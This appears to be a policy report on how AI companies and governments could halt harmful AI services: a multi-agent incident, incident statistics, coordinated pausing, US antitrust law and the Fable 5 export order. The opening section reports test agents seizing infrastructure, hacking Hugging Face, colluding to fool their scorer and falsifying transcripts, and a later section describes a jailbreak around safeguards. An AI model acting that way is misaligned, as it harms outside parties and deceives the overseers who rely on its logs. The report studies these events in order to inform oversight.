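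On 4 July the agents' heavy use knocked Artifactory offline. Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, replaced it with a rebuilt version, and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

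Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. Several of its security tools picked up signs of the intrusion, but nobody combined them into a full picture during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The last recorded action came on the afternoon of 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. Hugging Face stopped the attack without help from the company running the models.

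It took another week to identify the source. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a separate alarm alerted OpenAI staff to agents attacking the company's own systems, and they began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced, and the companies realised, nine days after the break-in began, that they were probably investigating the same incident. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* had earlier reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI noticed only after the attack was contained and someone had alerted the FBI. OpenAI said that report contained inaccuracies but did not name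 any, and its own timeline confirms the delay.

Even that timeline was incomplete. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May without breaking in, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event, but the researchers believed the probing went further than its report described.

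Little of this attack would have happened during an hour's investigation. Noze counts roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, 44% of them on the busiest day, so even that day's average hour accounts for less than 2% of the total. OpenAI's staff investigated the June alarm but drew the wrong conclusion. In July, Hugging Face knew about the harm but not its source. That information was in OpenAI's logs, but OpenAI was unaware of the harm. A government that wanted to order a stop on 12 July would not have known which model to name. Suspending every company's customer services would not have affected OpenAI's research systems either, so *s* in the formula above would have been close to zero.

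METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, whereas the first accounts had described a single agent stealing answers. As far as METR could tell, much of the effort was aimed at a check on the agents' methods that OpenAI had never built.

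Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, making one command look like another. This is the most troubling finding for anyone relying on logs to trigger a stop. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, and METR did not review OpenAI's report before publication.

METR's investigation was limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says the report discloses any other removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Its review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so the explanation of why the company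 reacted so late comes mainly from OpenAI. METR has since called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

To see how often detection leads to a stop, Perez studied 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses whose collection runs from 2003 to May 2026. Two AI models from rival companies, Claude and Codex, separately classified each incident under rules Perez had fixed in advance. Perez settled disagreements by a set procedure and personally decided the hard cases. Removing 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part left 1,213.

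In 972 of them, or 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, companies themselves made 76, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Only the remaining 32 came from a technical cutoff built into the system, the closest thing to a kill switch.

Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases, someone had the means but did not use them. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. The gap was legal or institutional in 506 of these cases, typically because nobody had clear authority to order a stop, and technical in 126. But technical gaps were more common in the cases most relevant to an AI emergency. They accounted for 30 of the 35 cases involving agents and other highly autonomous systems,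 and 51 of the 64 involving physical harm. A new legal power to order cuts would therefore not be enough for agents unless companies also built the means to carry them out.

The 80% figure probably overstates how often harmful systems go unstopped, because a stop that quietly prevents harm rarely reaches the database. The two models' answers matched in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases where the answers matched and found that 5 needed correction. Perez also set a rule that deepfakes and similar content count as legal gaps, and acknowledges that the large share of legal gaps depends heavily on that rule.

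The result for autonomous systems rests on few cases. Of the 30 with a technical gap, 23 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents, the kind of system that broke into Hugging Face two months after the data ends.

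## How rival companies could agree to cut back, and whether competition law lets them

When one AI company finds a danger that its rivals' models may share, the whole industry can cut back only if the rivals learn of the danger and act too. The companies could arrange this among themselves, without waiting for a government. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the most detailed plan. It proposes that all frontier companies stop work on similar models whenever one model fails a safety test. The plan mainly concerns the development and release of new models, so it would need changes to cover services that customers already use. It also raises a problem under competition law, which often makes it illegal for rivals to agree to supply less, whatever their motive.

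### Test, pause, notify, investigate, resume

Under the plan, the developer or an outside evaluator first tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping someone build a biological weapon. Alaga and Schuett leave open how bad a result must be to trigger a pause. They want the threshold to be high, because a pause is so intrusive, but low enough to catch every truly dangerous model.

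If a model fails, its developer stops training it and similar models, holds back their release, stops publishing related research, and restricts access to similar models already on sale. This last step cuts services, but it is a small part of the plan, and Alaga and Schuett omit it when they compare versions of the plan. Developers can't restrict access to open-weight models, so Alaga and Schuett want participating companies to offer frontier models only through an API.

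The developer then notifies its rivals directly, by a public announcement or through a third party, and the rivals take the same measures with their own similar models. Models might count as similar because of their design, size, training data or computing power, but Alaga and Schuett do not settle on a definition.

During the pause, the developer isolates the model, protects it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Rivals do not inspect the model, partly because of confidentiality. Work resumes once the model passes further tests, which should probably be harder and more varied than those it failed. Each company could decide for itself when to resume, but the rivals would then probably restart before the company whose model caused the pause. The companies could instead vote, or an auditor or regulator could decide.

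Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Companies promise nothing in advance. They publish their test results, and public pressure persuades them to pause. This is closest to current practice, but a single company that refuses may be enough to cause severe harm.
- **A pausing agreement.** Companies sign a contract to notify one another and pause, with financial penalties and an arbitrator. A company could still break the contract and pay the penalty. In a variant, each company signs separately with an industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which could make pausing a condition of membership.
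- **A shared auditor.** Every company hires the same auditor to test its models. If any model fails, the auditor alerts the others, and nobody resumes without its permission.
- **A legal requirement.** A law obliges companies to test and pause, and a regulator decides when they may resume.

Alaga and Schuett think companies should eventually face a legal requirement, but they prefer the shared auditor among the arrangements that need no new law. They also note that a company could trigger a joint pause dishonestly, either to hold its rivals back if it is ahead or to catch up if it is behind. They acknowledge that the scheme's benefits rest on plausible reasoning, with no evidence from practice.

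### Changing the scheme to cover running services

For a cut in services, the trigger would have to include harm in progress as well as failed tests. The companies would have to complete the steps within minutes or hours, so they would need staff on call at all times and switches they had already tested, and they would have to let the auditor probe live models without asking first. Cloud companies that sell the models would also have to take part. If the danger was, for example, a prompt that defeats safeguards, the companies could not notify one another publicly, because attackers would learn the prompt from the announcement.

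In this invented example, four companies share an auditor. At 9:00 one of them finds a prompt that makes its model help users break into hospital networks. It disables the affected function and sends the prompt to the auditor, which tries it on the other three companies' models. By 10:00 the auditor has found that two of the three are vulnerable and told those companies, and each disables the function while it trains a filter. The prompt fails on the fourth company's model, so that company keeps its service running, and hospitals' defenders can use it.

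This works because the auditor can find out which models have the weakness. If investigators know only that some commercial model is attacking hospitals, no test will clear the other models in time. The companies would then have to cut services that have failed no test, because of something a rival's model may have done. They would be much less willing to do this, and it would be harder to defend under competition law.

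The rule for resuming would also need to change, because suspending a service harms customers every hour, whereas pausing training costs the company time. A joint cut should therefore end automatically after a short period unless the auditor finds a reason to extend it.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic has come closest to promising a joint pause. In a June 2026 essay about AI systems that design their own successors, it said it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out Anthropic's requirements. Several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends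 it and who decides disputes. Anthropic was writing about development and made no similar offer to cut back its services.

If four companies each promise to cut back once the other three have done so, none of them will start. Such promises work only if an outside signal, such as an auditor's alert, makes all four act at once. Cuts to services would at least be quick to check, because anyone with an account can see whether a rival's chatbot still answers.

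In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a broader, three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, outside evaluators would work inside each company. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains what the second step might involve. A model that reached a certain capability, such as breaking into software at a given success rate, would need specified safety certificates before further development or release. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

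Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training, and the plan does not include cuts to existing services. Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would not cut existing services either.

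By the end of November, Amodei was relying more on legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would include limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and described stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Amodei's description of a pause is hard to reconcile with the June statement, in which Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary one. Other companies now have less reason to expect Anthropic to join a pause.

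The companies' joint commitments contain even less about stopping together. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Read strictly, the second promise would oblige a company to withdraw such a model even if it were already in use. But the commitments are voluntary, each company sets its own threshold and judges its own model, and none has to act because a rival's model has exceeded a threshold.

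In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. This could help a company learn that its model has the same weakness as a rival's, but the company remains free to do nothing about it.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 covers models in use as well as those in training. The signatories agreed to watch for dangers such as hacking and chemical threats, and to fix the problems they find. Each company decides for itself what to fix and how, and none has to suspend a service. The only joint activity they promised is regular meetings to set safety standards and best practices, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported. The text does not specify who will choose the outside auditors or what standards they will apply, according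 to NDTV Profit. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, Rugaber and colleagues reported. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although both sell frontier models through their clouds, so any plan for a joint cut based on the accord would have to include them.

### What volunteers achieved against Conficker

Rival companies have acted together in a computer emergency before, without a contract or an order. In November 2008 a worm called Conficker, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, began to spread through a flaw in Windows and went on to infect millions of computers. Each infected computer generated a list of 250 internet addresses every day and checked them for instructions, so the worm's author could command the whole network by registering just one address.

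Researchers worked out the formula and began registering the addresses before the author could. In February 2009, Microsoft announced that it was working with security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses, in a coalition that became known as the Conficker Working Group. The author responded with a version that would choose from 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national domains, such as those for Canada or Brazil. It was coded to start using the new list on 1 April, and in the few weeks before that date the volunteers persuaded registries around the world to block the addresses.

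The group largely kept the author from using the network, although some infected machines received updates. Only the owners could clean their computers, and millions were still infected years later. A review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security judged the blocking the group's main success and the clean-up its main failure.

The case is encouraging about notification. Competitors shared sensitive technical information quickly, and each closed the channels it controlled. It is much weaker evidence that AI companies would cut their services together. The registries lost almost no revenue by blocking meaningless addresses, whereas AI companies would be withdrawing their main product. The volunteers also knew the deadline weeks ahead, and they had no way to compel a registry that refused. In an AI emergency, if one large provider refused to cut back, every attacker the others had turned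 away could use its service instead.

### The law on agreements between competitors

US competition law is quite lenient about sharing information on a threat, as the Conficker volunteers did, but far stricter about competitors agreeing to sell less.

The main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, whose first section prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade to some degree, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. The federal government, a state or a private claimant must prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

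The agreement can be informal. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded minimum ticket prices. There was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed it, but the Supreme Court held that they had conspired, because each went along with the plan knowing that the others had received the same invitation. But companies do not break the law merely by behaving alike. If one airline cancels flights because of a storm and its rivals do the same after seeing the forecast, they have not made an agreement.

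Courts usually decide whether an agreement is unreasonable by weighing its benefits to competition against its harms, a method called the rule of reason. But some kinds of agreement, most famously price-fixing, are so likely to harm customers that courts condemn them without weighing anything. Lawyers call these agreements illegal *per se*, or automatically illegal.

An agreement to limit output can have the same effect as an agreement to fix prices. If the only three bakeries in a town agree to bake a third less bread, customers compete for the remaining loaves and the bakeries can charge more, even if they never discuss prices. Felstead describes output limits as the classic case of what the law forbids, and a coordinated pause takes that form. A joint cut in services fits the description even better than a development pause, because it takes away something customers already pay for.

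A good cause does not necessarily make a joint cutback legal. In 1983, about 100 lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, DC, refused to take new cases until the city raised their very low fees, which it soon did. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that their joint withdrawal of service was automatically illegal, even if higher fees meant better lawyers for the poor. AI companies in an emergency would differ in an important way, because they would not be seeking higher fees. But like the lawyers, they would be jointly withdrawing a service, in public and for a limited time.

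Safety arguments can fail under the rule of reason as well. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defence. Judges may ask how an agreement affects competition, but not whether competition is good for the public, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act. An AI company that defended a joint cutback in service by saying competition had become too dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

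### Applying the law to each version

Felstead has applied these rules to Alaga and Schuett's scheme for pausing development. The table extends that analysis to running services.

| Version | How it would cut services | Legal risk in the United States | Weakness in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides alone after a public warning | Low, if the companies have exchanged no assurances | Rivals may not follow |
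| Pausing agreement | A contract obliges all of them to cut when one reports a trigger | High, possibly automatic illegality | Companies' lawyers may advise against signing |
| Shared auditor | Each company has its own contract with the auditor, whose alert triggers the cut | Medium | Companies must trust one auditor's judgement |
| Legal requirement | A regulator orders the cut under a statute | Very low | Requires a law that does not yet exist |

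Felstead finds that the features that make a pause effective also make it legally dangerous. Commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defectors are the evidence a claimant needs to prove an agreement and its terms. A shared auditor reduces the legal risk because each company contracts with the auditor, not with its rivals. But if one company's failed test obliges another to stop selling, the separate contracts together still have the effect of an agreement between competitors.

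The design of the auditor's role could reduce that problem. In the hospital prompt example, each company cuts only because its own model has failed, and the fourth company keeps selling. The auditor could also tell each company only about its own model and leave the decision to that company. This protection disappears when nobody knows which model is responsible and every company has to cut.

Several competition lawyers think courts should, or would, be more lenient. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition overall, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which a restriction that serves a wider, legitimate collaboration is weighed by courts instead of being condemned automatically. If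 four companies jointly developed a fix for a shared flaw, they could argue that a six-hour suspension was a necessary part of that project. The argument would be weak if the cut were open-ended and involved no joint work.

Precedent offers some support for treating frontier AI differently. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court described output limits as ordinarily illegal, but it weighed the limits on televised college football instead of rejecting them automatically, because sports leagues cannot exist without some cooperation among teams. It still struck the limits down. Felstead also sees some merit in different treatment for frontier AI, because the people who would suffer from a catastrophe are mostly not parties to any sale.

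The strongest argument for leniency may be that companies would lose money by suspending their services, whereas a cartel reduces supply to raise profits. The argument would be less convincing if the companies raised prices during the shortage, as Chinese developers did when computing power ran short in early 2026, or used the idle chips to train new models. A credible plan would therefore forbid both.

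How the companies describe a cut also matters. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Clubic that the AI companies had put themselves in a difficult position by asking for a slowdown, when they could have emphasised joint safety procedures and treated slower releases as a consequence. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes agreeing to slow down together from investing jointly in safety research while each company sets its own schedule.

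Even a company with a good defence might prefer not to test it in court. Private claimants who win can recover three times their losses, and each company in the conspiracy can be liable for the full amount. Suppose four companies have a total of 60 million paying US subscribers, each paying $20 a month. A one-day suspension would cost subscribers about $40 million in lost service, so damages could reach $120 million. A 30-day suspension would cost them $1.2 billion, and damages could reach $3.6 billion. Business customers could claim much more. On these figures, the risk of damages alone should not stop large companies from joining a one-day cut in a serious emergency, but it could easily deter them from joining a long one.

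### European law

The European Union has a similar ban in Article 101 of its main treaty, and US approval of an agreement would not protect a company from it. Alaga and Schuett warn that even discussing plans to pause could breach the ban. A company that wants an exception must show that the agreement improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and does not eliminate it. A joint cut by every frontier company might not meet the last condition. The European Commission has already fined carmakers about $1 billion, according to Clubic, because they worked together on technology to clean exhaust gases and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The case is not a close precedent, because the carmakers' agreement made their product dirtier, while an AI cut would aim to make a product safer.

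### The fight over an exemption

Amodei recognised the legal problem in the September essay and suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers. Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would not wait for an exemption or legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then disclosed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Lehane did not think that work needed a waiver.

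These statements soon became evidence in a lawsuit. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests entirely on public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The claimants allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They claim that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026).

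The claimants' theory resembles the one in *Interstate Circuit*, with Amodei's essay in place of the letter. The theory's weak point is that the companies' heads endorsed slower progress without settling how much slower, for how long or on which models. To cut services jointly, the companies would have to settle all three, so their agreement would be easier to prove.

Officials showed little sympathy for an exemption. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called the request an election ploy and a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects Ferguson's and other officials'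 reactions. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that companies don't need an exemption because the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, took a similar view and offered to meet any frontier company with a concrete concern.

Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies also feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The companies kept trying, and in October *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to let them coordinate a slowdown of development. Congress had not passed one by early December.

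The officials and the companies are partly talking about different things. Kanter and Woodward are probably right that companies can already share attack methods, test models together and warn one another. But a company cannot tell from a general assurance about safety cooperation whether it may agree with its rivals to switch off a service.

### Legal ways to cut together

Companies can avoid the legal risk of agreeing with rivals if each publishes its own emergency policy. A policy might say, for example, that the company will disable a function when an auditor shows that its model is helping attackers. If several companies receive the same warning and each follows its own policy, they will cut back at about the same time. Alaga and Schuett advise companies that take this route against discussing their plans to pause or encouraging rivals to pause. Anthropic's promise to slow down if others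 do is riskier under competition law. The condition protects Anthropic from losing ground, but it also makes the promise look like an offer that rivals can accept.

Agencies can reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. They later asked for comments on a replacement but had not issued one when AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* appeared. Woodward said in September 2026 that the department was considering guidance on AI safety. A possible model is the two agencies' 2014 statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, though it does not cover agreements on output or release dates. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that US policy can allow joint testing and information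 sharing without giving up its core principles.

The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan, and it has done so quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, the department and the FTC promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. In early April, the department cleared a plan by five medical distributors to work with the government on getting protective equipment to hospitals. Those companies wanted to increase supply, so their plan was easier to clear than a joint cut would be. Such a clearance also does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

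Congress could protect companies more fully by exempting them from antitrust law or requiring them to cut back. Felstead considers a statutory duty the cleanest solution because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. A duty would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as writing in September that regulating all US frontier companies would be the most effective form of pacing because it covers the unwilling. But the magazine argues that such rules would benefit Anthropic and crush new competitors. Companies may lobby for a duty together, since the Supreme Court has long held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit joint appeals to the government.

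An informal request from an official gives no such protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and gone along with their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this did not make the scheme lawful, because the companies had not used the approval procedure Congress had provided. If the AI companies all suspended service because a White House adviser asked them to by phone, they could face the same difficulty. The president's signature on the September accord does not exempt them from competition law either.

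An approval procedure that might suit an AI emergency already exists. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government mobilise industry, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, but Congress exempted section 708, which remains in force. The Trump administration has used it for nuclear fuel companies and, in June 2026, for munitions makers, as Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains.

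The government has to start the process and consult the industry. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the FTC, must find that the agreement is necessary for a national-defence purpose and that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve it. The government normally publishes the agreement and holds the meetings in public, except for secret matters. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, provided they do not use it to break the law on purpose. Section 708 also gives them a defence against claims for breach of contract if they acted under an approved agreement during an emergency. This would matter to a provider that had promised uninterrupted service. Mondaq notes that no court has ruled in a published decision on how far the protection goes.

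The pandemic showed how long the procedure can take. On 27 March 2020, President Trump delegated the power to make such agreements to the secretaries of health and homeland security. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) held a public meeting in May, and an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies took effect on 17 August, more than 20 weeks after the delegation. The first detailed plan under the agreement, which covered protective equipment, followed in December.

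An AI emergency may be over in days, so the companies and the government would need to have an agreement approved beforehand that specifies the auditor, the triggers, the affected functions and a time limit. The agreement could then allow companies to cut services within minutes of an alert. Section 708 does not require that an agreement increase supply, and defence under the Act includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a plan to stop AI-driven attacks on hospitals or power grids could plausibly qualify. Participation would remain voluntary, however, so a company that had not signed could keep its service running and take on its rivals' customers.

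## What governments can already order

A government can order companies to cut back even if they would never join a voluntary agreement. But few governments have a law written for stopping AI services, and none has ordered every frontier company to cut back at once. The nearest American precedent, the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, applied to one company and relied on export law. Several older emergency laws might apply more broadly, but no president has used them to cut back an AI service.

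### The order against Anthropic

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed.

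An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which it did not describe. The models stayed up. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., so the company took between four and five hours to carry out the order. Accounts often reduce these events to the 90-minute deadline. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) attaches that deadline to the written order, but Axios' more detailed account places it in the phone call hours earlier.

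In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience and cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood the real concern to be Amazon's jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. That concern doesn't match the stated reason well, because export law applies only to the foreign risk and a jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign spy.

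Anthropic argued that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It warned that if the government applied the same standard to every company, it would essentially halt all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company later tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious part of Amazon's demonstration.

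*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, on the government's side, described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix it or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Both sides may have been so confident because they were assessing different risks. Anthropic was judging what Amazon had extracted, while officials seem to have worried about what else a bypass might release from an unusually capable model. Anthropic's evidence is stronger on what Amazon extracted, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders judge the wider risk.

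Politics also makes the episode harder to interpret. The Pentagon had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On the night of the order, Albergotti (2026) reasoned in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that other laboratories would face the same restriction if it was a real policy and not retribution. No other laboratory received a similar order in the following weeks, although OpenAI soon had to delay a release.

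### Eighteen days to full restoration

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 remained. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, first on its own platforms, and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible.

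Under Lutnick's conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to major new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Its new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

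Lutnick's letter, which the law firm Spencer Fane quotes, reserves the government's right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The firm notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and guarantees no process. The commitments also bind only Anthropic, so the government cannot use them against a rival whose model has the same weakness.

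One proposal from the settlement could help in a wider emergency. Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. In June the government had no agreed measure for jailbreaks of even one company's models. With a common scale, a government could compare the same jailbreak across several companies' models before deciding how many of them to restrict.

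### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about exports to China, but it had never sent one this broad. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had also never before used the Act's power over emerging technologies.

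The procedure is quick because few people have to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, do not have to approve an is-informed letter. S&P Global (2026) reported that the three departments did not review this one. Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and cited the government's own assessment of the risks.

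Whether the letter was lawful depends on what counts as an export. Fable 5 users receive answers but never see the model's weights or source code. Under the export rules, a "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

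The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds that the rules do not treat giving a foreigner an ordinary finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct its source code.

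Rozenshtein instead considers the model's weights, its outputs and foreign use separately. The weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees. Some outputs, such as working attack code, might count as controlled information. A ban on all foreign use is the hardest to justify. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein still considers the government's legal theory plausible on its face. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. In August five senators were still asking the administration which legal powers it intended to use in future.

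If the theory holds, Commerce could reach every American developer at once by sending them all the same letter, much as it wrote to the leading makers of chip-design software in May 2025. It could also publish one rule for all models above a certain capability. The Biden administration briefly controlled model weights through such a rule, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

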